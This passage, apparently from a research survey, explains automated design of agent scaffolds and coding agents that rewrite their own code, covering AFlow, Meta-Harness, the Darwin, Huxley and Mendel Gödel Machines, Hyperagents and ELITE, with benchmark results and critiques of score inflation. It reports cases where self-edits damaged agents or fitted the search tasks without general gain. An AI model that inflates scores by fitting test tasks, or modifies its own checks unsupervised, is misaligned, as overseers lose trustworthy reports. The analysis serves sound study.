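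On DROP and MMLU, agents from the version that ignored earlier designs broke even after about 15,000 questions. In every other case, the designed agent stayed more expensive per correct answer, however many questions it handled. Cost per correct answer is a suitable measure for tasks where a wrong answer loses only the price of the call. Where mistakes have serious consequences, as in medicine, a few more points of accuracy could justify a higher price.

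### AFlow and a tree of workflows

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, blamed the weaknesses of Meta Agent Search on its archive, a single growing list. They still searched over code but arranged the history as a tree. Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go, builds a tree of possible moves and explores promising branches more often. AFlow uses a variant in which each node is a complete scaffold and each branch is one change to a scaffold. The scaffolds are mostly fixed pipelines, which Zhang and colleagues call workflows.

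They also made the space easier to search. The model, its temperature and its output format stay fixed, so the designer changes only the prompts and the code that connects the calls. It can use ready-made building blocks called operators, such as one that generates several answers and combines them, or one that reviews and revises an answer.

Each round begins by choosing a scaffold to modify from among the best so far and the blank starting template. If there are *n* of these, AFlow picks number *i*, with score *s*, with probability

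$$P_i = \lambda\,\frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha(s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

where λ is 0.2 and α is 0.4. The first part gives every scaffold an equal chance, and the second favours high scores. If three scaffolds score 80, 75 and 70 out of 100, their chances are about 76%, 16% and 8%. The equal share keeps the weaker ones, including the blank template, in play.

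The designer then receives the chosen scaffold, every earlier change to it, whether each change helped, and logs of the scaffold's mistakes, and it makes one new change. AFlow runs the new scaffold five times on the validation problems and records the result with its parent, so that the designer can avoid repeating a failed idea when the search returns to that parent. In one search on GSM8K, adding a review step that altered answers without further reasoning reduced accuracy. Adding a step that rephrased each problem also reduced accuracy, because the rephrasing overemphasized discounts.

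Zhang and colleagues ran AFlow for 20 rounds, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the designer and GPT-4o-mini inside the scaffolds. Over six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and question answering, AFlow averaged 80.3, compared with 76.0 for the best hand-made method and 72.8 for a single model call. They also ran Meta Agent Search for 30 rounds with the same two models, and it averaged 67.2.

That last figure needs some caution. Meta Agent Search did worse than a single model call on five of the six benchmarks, by 18 points on one set of programming problems. This is surprising for an algorithm that can begin with good hand-made agents and keep the best, so the gap may partly reflect how Zhang and colleagues set up the algorithm. AFlow also differs from Meta Agent Search in several ways at once, including its tree, operators, repeated testing and detailed logs. Zhang and colleagues tested the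 operators separately only on GSM8K, where AFlow scored 93.5% with them and 93.1% without. A single call scored 92.7%, which left little room for a difference.

The performance of AFlow's scaffolds depended on the model they called. On a set of programming problems, the scaffold AFlow found using GPT-4o-mini scored 94.7% with that model. A scaffold it found using DeepSeek-V2.5 also scored 94.7% with DeepSeek, but only 90.8% with GPT-4o-mini, slightly below a hand-designed method that votes among five answers.

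AFlow is cheap enough for other researchers to use as a standard method. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports spending about $44 on a 20-round AFlow search, which produced a short Python script. A successor, *HierFlow* (2026), divides a task into subtasks and runs a small tree search over the code for each.

### Meta-Harness and a designer that reads the records

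Meta Agent Search gives its designer each earlier agent's code and overall score. From a score of 40%, the designer can tell that an agent often fails, but not why. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the designer a folder for each earlier candidate, containing its source code, its scores, and traces that list every prompt, reply and tool call from its runs. Evaluating one candidate can produce up to ten million tokens of these records, far more than fits into a prompt.

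The designer must therefore be able to look things up. Lee and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent searches the folders with ordinary command-line tools, opens selected files and then writes a new scaffold as a Python program. In one search it read a median of 82 files before each proposal. About 40% of these were source code and another 40% were traces.

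In Meta-Harness, the designer makes many of the decisions that earlier search algorithms made with formulas. There is no rule for choosing a parent, so the designer may build on any earlier scaffold or on none. The surrounding program checks that each proposal runs, evaluates it and stores the records. When the designer has two goals, such as high accuracy and short prompts, the search returns every scaffold that no other scaffold beats on both. A typical search evaluates about 60 scaffolds over 20 iterations and takes a few hours.

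Lee and colleagues used a text-classification task, described below, to test whether the traces matter. They varied which records the designer could see and measured accuracy on the tasks that guided the search. When the designer saw only code and scores, its best scaffold reached 41.3% accuracy. Adding written summaries of the runs gave 38.7%. With full access to the traces, the best scaffold reached 56.7%, and even the median scaffold reached 50.0%.

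They also included a version with no history, in which the designer made independent proposals from the same starting point. Its best scaffold reached 44.2%, higher than the versions with scores or summaries. This agrees with what El and colleagues found for Meta Agent Search. A list of earlier programs and their scores may help no more than starting fresh, whereas a capable designer can use detailed evidence of what went wrong. All the versions had the same number of evaluations, but the designer with full access read far more text.

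### What Meta-Harness found

In the classification task, a model receives labelled examples one at a time and must then label new cases. The three datasets cover criminal charges, diseases and the ingredients of chemical reactions. Lee and colleagues kept the model, GPT-OSS-120B, frozen and searched through 40 scaffolds. The scaffold they chose averaged 48.6% on test cases, compared with 40.9% for ACE, a strong hand-made scaffold, and its prompts were less than a quarter as long. The chosen scaffold makes a single model call, with a prompt that lists all possible labels, gives one relevant example of each and then shows pairs of similar cases with different labels to make the boundaries between labels clearer.

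Most of the improvement came from the criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. On the chemical reactions, the scaffold did slightly worse than ACE. It averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, compared with ACE's 70.2%, so its advantage was not limited to the original three. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, applied Meta-Harness to a smaller model and found that a 25-point lead on criminal charges with one attempt per case fell to 3 points when both scaffolds had 64 attempts.

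The mathematics experiment gave the scaffold access to more than 500,000 solved problems, from which it could copy examples into the prompt. Meta-Harness tried 109 ways of choosing the examples. The winning method sorts each new problem into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or a general category, and applies a different selection rule to each category. On 200 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, it raised average accuracy over five models by 4.7 points compared with using no examples.

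Much of that gain came simply from having relevant examples. A standard keyword search raised accuracy by 3.4 points, and a search by meaning raised it by 4.0. Lee and colleagues call all five models held-out, but they chose the scaffold by its results with one of them, GPT-OSS-20B. The scaffold still carried over to the other four, which had no part in the search for it and improved by 1.6 to 8.7 points.

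The third experiment used the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and started from two hand-written agents, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. According to the search log, the designer's first two proposals each combined a repair to the agent's code with new instructions about cleaning up files, and both lowered the score. From the records, the designer identified the instructions as common to both failures and guessed that they made the agent delete files it still needed. It removed the instructions and kept the repairs, and most of the loss disappeared.

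Three more attempts to change the agent's control logic failed. The seventh proposal left that logic unchanged and added a step at the start that lists the available files, programming languages and installation tools in the first prompt. The agent then no longer had to use its first few calls to find these things out. This proposal, which added about 80 lines, became the best candidate.

With Claude Opus 4.6, the resulting scaffold completed 76.4% of the 89 tasks, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, a lead of one or two tasks. Another hand-made agent had a published score of 81.8%, which Lee and colleagues could not reproduce from its public code. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the scaffold reached 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for the best hand-made agent. They searched and tested on the same tasks because they considered the benchmark too small to divide. They looked for task-specific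 answers in the code and used an automatic check for copied text, but these checks don't remove the advantage of picking the candidate that happened to do best on those tasks.

Newer models have since exceeded these scores. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completes 89.9% of the tasks in the revised Terminal-Bench 2.1 with plain Terminus 2.

### Gains that turn into losses

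Xia and colleagues also reran Meta-Harness to see whether its improvements carry over to a different benchmark. They started with a small hand-written coding agent that used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and ran the search on 100 programming tasks. The evolved scaffold did better than the original on those tasks. On DeepSWE, a separate set of 113 programming tasks, it had a success rate of 69.0%, compared with 73.2% for the original.

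Their analysis explains why a strong agent is easy to damage. Let *p* be the original success rate, *r* the share of failed tasks that the new scaffold recovers, and *q* the share of solved tasks that it now fails. The change in the success rate is

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,q$$

The Meta-Harness scaffold solved nearly half of the tasks that the original agent failed, which added 12.7 points. It also failed about 23% of the tasks that the original agent solved, which lost 16.8 points. With a weaker agent that solved only 30% of the tasks, the same two rates would have produced a net gain of about 26 points. This may be one reason early results with GPT-3.5 looked so impressive.

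Xia and colleagues' own method adds short pieces of advice that appear only in particular situations, and rejects advice that depends on the solution to one task. It fixed about as many failed tasks as Meta-Harness but broke fewer that had previously succeeded, and it raised the DeepSWE score to 76.4%.

Other work keeps the basic arrangement of Meta-Harness. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026), a coding agent reads earlier candidates and their runs, then writes a new version of a small hand-written agent. *MoMHa* (2026) scores candidates on safety and token use as well as accuracy.

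The designer in Meta-Harness is a language model inside a scaffold, Claude Code, which the search leaves unchanged. Hu and colleagues had already pointed out in 2024 that the designer is an agent too, so the same kind of search could improve it.

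## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

A fixed designer can only improve other programs, but a designer that is itself a coding agent can also edit its own source code, with the same tools it uses on any other software. A good edit lets the new agent solve more tasks and may also help it write better successors. The idea is much older than language models. In its original form, a program could change itself only after proving that the change would be beneficial.

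### From proofs to tests

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a program in 2003 and called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves. According to the survey by Ren and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, the machine looks for possible changes to its own code while it collects rewards from its environment. It adopts a change only when it can prove that the change will increase the total reward it can expect in future. The proof has to account for every later change the machine might make to itself. The machine can rewrite any of its parts, including those that propose changes and prove theorems.

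Nobody has found a practical way to supply such proofs for a modern agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a tool for running tests. The tool's effect depends on the model's training and on the task, even though it may seem certain to help. A tool designed for one setup can confuse an agent in another. Proving a benefit would require a theorem about how a model with billions of weights responds to the tool. Instead of proving that a change helps, Zhang and colleagues make the change, run the agent on a benchmark and look at the score.

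Replacing the Gödel machine's proof with a benchmark score makes self-modification practical but gives up much of the guarantee. A benchmark covers a limited set of tasks, and an agent's score varies from run to run. The score also measures only what the agent can do now, whereas the proof covers the consequences for all later versions.

Benchmarks do, however, automate work that people once had to do. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues note that it relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules.

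Two systems used language models for self-modification before the Darwin Gödel Machine or at about the same time. Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) in 2023. It uses one agent to generate others and updates that agent based on how good the resulting solutions are. Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison introduced the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) in 2025. It uses the same agent to solve coding problems and to edit its own code, building on its best version so far.

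### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses one agent for both jobs, but it keeps an archive of earlier versions and can return to any of them. Its first agent runs the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024 in a loop with two tools. A bash tool runs commands, and an edit tool shows or replaces whole files, so the model has to rewrite an entire file to change one line. Zhang and colleagues kept the agent this simple to leave room for improvement.

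Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. Every agent *i* has a weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(a_i - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

where *a* is the share of benchmark tasks that the agent solved and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. Its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solved half of the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of a childless agent that solved a fifth of them. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and its advantage almost disappears. The search therefore favours strong agents but moves on from those it has already explored.

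A separate model, OpenAI's o1, chooses what to change in the parent. It receives the parent's source code and the record of a task that the parent failed, including the attempted repair, the benchmark's private tests and their results. It then proposes one improvement that should help with any software project, written like a request on GitHub. The parent receives this request as an ordinary coding task and edits its own code to complete it.

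Because o1 sees the private tests, its request could reveal the answers to particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the edits and found no sign of this.

The search then tests the new agent in stages to save money. It first gives the agent ten tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it can, the agent attempts another 50. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts 140 more, for a total of 200.

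The search archives any agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, and discards the rest. On SWE-bench, self-editing left nearly half of the new agents unable to meet this requirement.

An agent can rewrite its own prompts, tools and control logic, but not the models' weights, the formula for choosing parents, the rule for entering the archive, the benchmark or the instructions to o1. Schmidhuber's design lets the machine change much more of itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could also rewrite the code that trains their models, but they did not try this.

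### Results after 80 iterations

On SWE-bench Verified, the best agent after 80 iterations solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

For Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit the agent. Success rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Part of the larger gain probably came from selecting agents that happened to do well on those 50 tasks. The SWE-bench figure has no similar check for luck, because it comes from the same tasks that the search used to choose its agents.

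Many of the edits repaired obvious weaknesses in the first agent. Some let the edit tool show selected lines and replace a single piece of text. Others made the agent attempt a task several times and ask a model to choose the best solution. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, also lists a step that checks a repair before submitting it and a record of earlier attempts and why they failed. A human engineer would probably have thought of most of these changes.

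Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have dropped them. Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions of the search to measure how much it gained from self-editing and from keeping lower-scoring agents.

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
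| Always edits the highest scorer, as SICA does | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every edit, as in ADAS | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, the search made almost no progress, because each edit had to start from whatever code the previous edit produced.

Self-editing mattered less, since the SWE-bench score still rose from 20% to 39% when the first agent made all the edits and never benefited from any of them. So 19 of the 30 points gained did not require an agent that improves its own ability to edit. The other 11 points may be partly due to higher spending, since the full search cost more than twice as much as this fixed-designer version, which cost about $10,000. All versions ran for the same number of iterations, but their spending was not matched.

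A gap of this size could also be due to chance, although the full search gave stable results on Polyglot. Its three runs on that benchmark averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

### Changing the model or the benchmark

An evolved agent is more useful if it also works with models other than the one that helped create it. Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with other models and tested the first agent and the best SWE-bench agent on 200 tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0% and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. With o3-mini, they scored 23.0% and 33.0%.

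In the first agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor. The crude edit tool may have been holding it back.

The agent evolved on Polyglot had a much smaller advantage over the first agent when the model was changed. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first agent scored 32.0% on the full benchmark and the evolved agent 33.3%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 35.6% and 36.8%. Each difference is about three of the 225 tasks. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first agent raised its score from 14.2% to 32.0%, a slightly larger gain than 80 iterations of evolution had produced with o3-mini.

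Zhang and colleagues also tested each evolved agent on the other benchmark. The SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly matching the Polyglot agent. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the initial agent. The edits from the SWE-bench run seem to have been more general, perhaps because its tasks involve finding and changing code across several files, whereas most Polyglot tasks need a new solution in a single file.

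All of these models are old. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) tested a 49-line agent whose only tool was a command line. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 78.0% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The samples differ, but a current model in a minimal scaffold clearly far outperforms the best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine found in 2025. The Darwin Gödel Machine's percentages are therefore weak evidence of how much self-editing would add today.

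### Whether better coding means better self-editing

The Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents for their ability to solve coding tasks, but it also needs agents that can produce good successors. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two abilities go together because an agent modifying its own code is itself doing a coding task. If they are right, an agent's score on a coding benchmark measures both.

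The argument is strongest for the work the agent does itself. It receives a written request, finds the relevant code and makes the change, much as it does on SWE-bench. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses o1 to work out which change would help, and no benchmark score measures how well the agent could do that.

Some evidence suggests that the agents became better at editing themselves. In the full search, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every edit. But the share was also 32.5% when the agents edited themselves without an archive, so self-editing alone did not make the edits more reliable.

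In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested how well the scores that guide a search predict the later success of an agent's descendants. For the scores that SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine use, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44 across SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. A good coding agent is thus somewhat more likely to have good descendants, but some mediocre agents have more successful descendants than some high scorers.

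### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses this problem by judging an agent partly by the agents that descend from it. Its name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley and his concept of a clade, a group that consists of an ancestor and all its descendants. For an agent *a* with clade *C*(*a*), Wang and colleagues estimate its promise as

$$\frac{\sum_{b \in C(a)} \text{passed}(b)}{\sum_{b \in C(a)} \left(\text{passed}(b) + \text{failed}(b)\right)}$$

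The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by the share of tests passed by its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent passed 4 of 10 tests and its two children each passed 14 of 20. The clade passed 32 of 50, or 64%. Another agent passed 5 of 10, but its children passed only 3 of 20 and 5 of 20, so its clade scores 26%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be slightly more likely to select the second agent, because its own score is higher, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would be much more likely to select the first. On two benchmarks, the clade score had correlations of 0.63 and 0.78 with the later success of descendants.

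For each agent, the search draws a random number from a probability distribution based on its clade's passes and failures, then chooses the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when a clade has few results, so a little-tested agent can be chosen even if its clade doesn't have the highest share of passes.

Wang and colleagues also changed when testing happens. The Darwin Gödel Machine creates an agent and immediately tests it on a batch of tasks, even if it fails the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine runs one test at a time and decides after each whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one. At the end it returns the agent it can most confidently rate as good, rather than the one with the highest raw score. For example, it would normally choose an agent that passed 50 out of 60 tests over one that passed all three of its tests.

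On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the best agent from this search scored 56.7%, while the best agents from SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 50.0% and 53.3%. That lead is only two to four tasks. The saving in computation is clearer, since the search used less than half the Darwin Gödel Machine's processor time. SICA stopped early, after repeated errors. Wang and colleagues also evolved an agent with GPT-5 mini, then ran it with the larger GPT-5 on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, where it matched the best officially checked human-designed agents.

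The paper also connects the method to Schmidhuber's original machine. It proves that a system that knew the true value of every clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests can be repeated under identical conditions, that every edit uses the same resources and that proofs use none. Schmidhuber's machine, by contrast, ran only once and had to spend time on its proofs. The actual search also has only an estimate of clade value from a few hundred tests, so the theorem explains the choice of measure but guarantees nothing about the agents the search produces.

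### Comparing runs before an edit

Better selection does not help an agent make better edits. In both the Darwin and Huxley versions, each edit responds to a single failed run. That run may have failed because of a general weakness in the agent or because of something peculiar to the task, and one record is often not enough to tell which.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's selection method and adds two kinds of comparison. In one, the agent sees its own runs on two different tasks and looks for a weakness they share. In the other, it sees how an agent from a different line of descent handled the same task. If the other agent succeeded, the difference may show what to change. The runs are already in the archive, so the comparisons need no extra tests, but the search favours tasks that some agent has already failed so that different lines attempt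 the same tasks more often.

A simple model shows why comparing failures might help. Suppose a task succeeds only if five parts of the scaffold work, and one of them is broken. An editor who sees one failure and picks one of the five at random has a one in five chance of choosing the broken part. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only two parts with the first, the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, and comparison speeds up the search in their simulations. But they set the advantage of comparison by hand, and the speedup disappears when they set it to zero. The argument therefore depends on whether a language model can find the common cause, which has to be tested by experiment.

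Liu and colleagues tested two search methods, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Mendel Gödel Machine, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model. They gave each method 200 tests and 24 edits. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the starting agent scored 68.3%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent 73.3% and the Mendel Gödel Machine's best agent 78.3%. The corresponding scores on Polyglot were 50.8%, 77.9% and 93.2%.

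The 15-point lead on Polyglot is large, but smaller differences in this experiment may be noise. When Liu and colleagues removed only the comparison between lines of descent, the score fell to 74.6%. That is below the Huxley-Gödel Machine's, even though this version still had a source of evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine lacks.

The comparisons also seem to produce more general edits. Liu and colleagues ran the agents evolved on Polyglot unchanged on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs. The initial agent solved 16.7% of the tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent 13.3% and the Mendel Gödel Machine's agent 26.7%. On repairs in several programming languages, they scored 41.7%, 43.3% and 55.0% respectively. The scaffolds evolved on SWE-bench Verified also carried over to two DeepSeek models, where the Mendel version averaged 70.8%, compared with 47.5% for the initial agent.

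### Making the improvement procedure editable

None of these searches lets the agent rewrite the procedure that decides what to improve. That procedure also ties the Darwin Gödel Machine to programming. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that getting better at writing poetry does not make an agent better at editing its own code.

Zhang and colleagues combine two agents in one program, which they call a hyperagent. The task agent solves problems, and the meta agent reads past results and edits the program, including its own instructions. The initial task agent makes a single model call. The meta agent has a command line and a file editor, and receives little more than the location of the code and the earlier results. The archive and the selection of parents work much as they do in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

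On Polyglot, this more general system did about as well as the original. Over five runs, the median score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. The larger benefit came in two non-coding tasks. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted or rejected a research paper. In the other, it writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. During the search, the reward was for walking, while the final test required one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

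| Search method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The hyperagents did better than the hand-adapted version on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment gives stronger evidence that the agents could do the adapting themselves. The first agent's score of zero for paper decisions exaggerates the progress, because that agent failed by giving its answers in the wrong format, and part of the improvement was learning to give valid ones.

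A further experiment tested whether the agents had become better at improving agents in general. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on paper decisions and robot rewards, stopped them from changing further, and gave them 50 attempts to build a grader for solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The median grader scored 0.630 on held-out tasks, whereas with the original meta agent the median stayed at zero. Transferring only the meta agent produced nearly the whole gain, while transferring only the task agent produced little.

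The evolved code suggests that this happened because the meta agents had added tools that are useful for improving almost any agent. These were a program that tracked scores across generations and a memory for conclusions and plans. One memory entry recorded that a recent version had become too willing to accept papers and that an earlier correction had gone too far.

The advantage faded with a longer search. After 200 iterations in which the meta agents could keep changing, those that started with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610. The difference was not significant, so earlier experience may mainly save time. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The tasks, the evaluator and the rule for choosing parents also stayed fixed in the main experiments, although a preliminary experiment let agents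 change that rule.

### One agent as its own optimizer

Xu's paper, from September 2026, describes a still simpler system, in which a single agent works through a batch of tasks, reads the complete records of its runs and rewrites its own scaffold. The new version then handles the next batch and the next round of editing. The system has no archive, no separate model for diagnosis and no fixed list of parts that the agent may edit.

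Each batch contains 60 tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks, so an edit has to suit several kinds of work, including command-line jobs, software repair and customer service at a simulated bank. Xu borrowed another idea from neural network training, which is to make large changes early and smaller ones later. The agent may add up to 500 lines of code in the first round, but only 100 in the fifth. In earlier trials without a limit, the scaffold accumulated rules that applied only to individual tasks.

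With GPT-5.6 Sol, the scaffold grew from 49 lines to 430 in five rounds, then to 524 after two more rounds on a new benchmark. Other models produced scaffolds between 221 and 1,086 lines long in the first five rounds. Although the models were free to make different changes, all four that Xu tested added code to shorten long command outputs, set time limits for commands, and remove or shorten old parts of the conversation. Three also added a check that the work was complete before the agent stopped.

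| Model | 49-line scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Production scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 60.6 | 59.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 55.1 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 37.2 | 54.8 |

These are average scores on held-out tasks from the five benchmarks. The production scaffolds are Codex for the GPT models and Claude Code for the GLM models. Two models gained about five points and matched a scaffold that professional engineers had built. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's average gain came from Terminal-Bench, where its score rose by 18 points.

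On five benchmarks not used in the search, the same model's average rose from 58.5 to 70.9, but nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, which involves searching a large document collection. There, the small scaffold often crashed because it passed the model more text than the model could accept. Once the agent learned to cut long outputs, the score rose from 34 to 90. On SWE-bench Verified, where the small scaffold rarely had this problem, the score stayed at 78.0%.

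With GPT-5.6 Luna, the process made the scaffold worse. In the first round, the model added code that deleted old messages when a conversation became long. This sometimes removed the user's request, so the agent went back over its work until time ran out. The model analyzed the records, classified this as useless repetition, and reduced the limit on retained conversation from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three rounds. The final scaffold scored nine points below the original.

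Xu's system accepts any new version that runs, stays within the line limit and changes only the scaffold. It never checks whether the new version scores higher than the old one. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger model, made a harmful edit that the system accepted. During the later rounds on a new benchmark, the model added a rule that made one category of an earlier benchmark impossible to complete.

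### Improvement without task scores

Xu's agent receives the scores from its previous batch. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026), Ren, Rong and colleagues asked whether an agent could improve without attempting any benchmark tasks during the search. They named their method ELITE, short for "Explore-then-Integrate".

In each generation, the agent reads its own code and proposes seven different improvements. It implements each in a separate copy of itself. Simple automatic checks remove copies that do not run properly. The agent then reads the surviving versions, works out which changes would fit together and writes a new version that combines them. In one case, it combined a change that let it read a command's full output with another that reported whether the command had succeeded. The new version must pass stricter checks, including a short trial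 of its main functions, before it replaces the old one.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley versions, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the same starting agent. The other two methods used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their searches. The scores in the table are averages over three runs.

| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Search time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
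| First agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 hours | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 hours | $8 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained nearly 27 points on the tasks that guided its search and nothing on the other two benchmarks. Its gains transferred much better in 2025, when the agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the first agent's Polyglot score. One possible reason is that the newer model started with fewer general weaknesses for the search to repair, so more of the apparent gain came from adapting to particular tasks. ELITE never ran the SWE-bench Pro tasks during its search, so all three of its scores come from held-out tasks.

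A variation on ELITE supports this explanation. Ren and colleagues tested the seven copies on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks in each round and kept the highest scorer instead of combining changes. In the only run of this version, the score on SWE-bench Pro rose to 91.7%, but the scores on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot fell to 70.0% and 62.0%.

ELITE still has to check whether each program works. Without the automatic checks, the final agents did worse than the first agent on all three benchmarks. Ren and colleagues also tested the seven copies from one run's first generation that produced an accepted version. Six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, but the seventh scored 3.3%. Over ten generations of the same run, the search accepted five new versions, and two of them were worse than the versions they replaced, even though they had passed the checks.

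ELITE also improved mini-swe-agent, an established small coding agent written by people, with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. The agent's score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, by eight points on SWE-bench Verified, and by six points on Polyglot. These results come from a single search, but they suggest that a current model can find useful improvements to a scaffold by reading its code, without benchmark scores to show which changes helped.

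## How much of the gain belongs to the scaffold

A search for scaffolds makes very many attempts at its tasks, so a better final score can mean that the search found a better program, or only that it had more chances. Two checks help separate these explanations. One gives every method a matched budget, meaning the same number of attempts and the same feedback. The other runs the chosen scaffold on held-out tasks, which played no part in choosing it.

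### A seven-point gain on Terminal-Bench

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search whose results look strong before either check. The search started with an agent whose only tool was a command line. One copy of GPT-5.4 solved the tasks, a second read the records and reported why each task had succeeded or failed, and a third edited the scaffold's seven kinds of file. These included the system prompt, the tools, a long-term memory and "middleware", which is code that runs between model calls, for example to check the work before the agent may finish.

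Every edit came with a prediction of which tasks it would fix and which it might break. After the next round, the search compared the prediction with the results and undid edits that failed. About a third of the predicted fixes came true, roughly five times the rate expected by chance. But the predictions included only 11% of the tasks that the edits broke, about twice the chance rate.

Success on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0% in ten rounds, which took about 32 hours. OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, reached 71.9%. To find the source of the gain, Lin, Liu and colleagues added each evolved part separately to the starting scaffold. Success rose to 75.3% with the memory, 73.0% with the tools and 71.9% with the middleware, but fell to 67.4% with the new system prompt. The three gains add up to more than the complete scaffold's gain, partly because several parts made the agent repeat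 the same final checks.

The search and the final test used the same 89 tasks, which can inflate a score in two ways. The first is luck. Suppose an agent always solves 47 of the tasks, never solves 12, and solves each of the other 30 half the time. Its true success rate is 69.7%. If task *i* succeeds with probability *p*, and the evaluator runs each of *N* tasks *R* times, the measured score has a standard deviation of

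$$\sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{R}}$$

With two runs per task, the standard deviation is 2.2 points. The best of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best score in a search through ten equally good scaffolds would therefore be about 73%, a gain of more than three points from selection alone.

The second way is fitting to the tasks used in the search. A scaffold can store facts that help with particular tasks, such as which version of a program to install. The improvement on those tasks is real, but it doesn't carry over to others.

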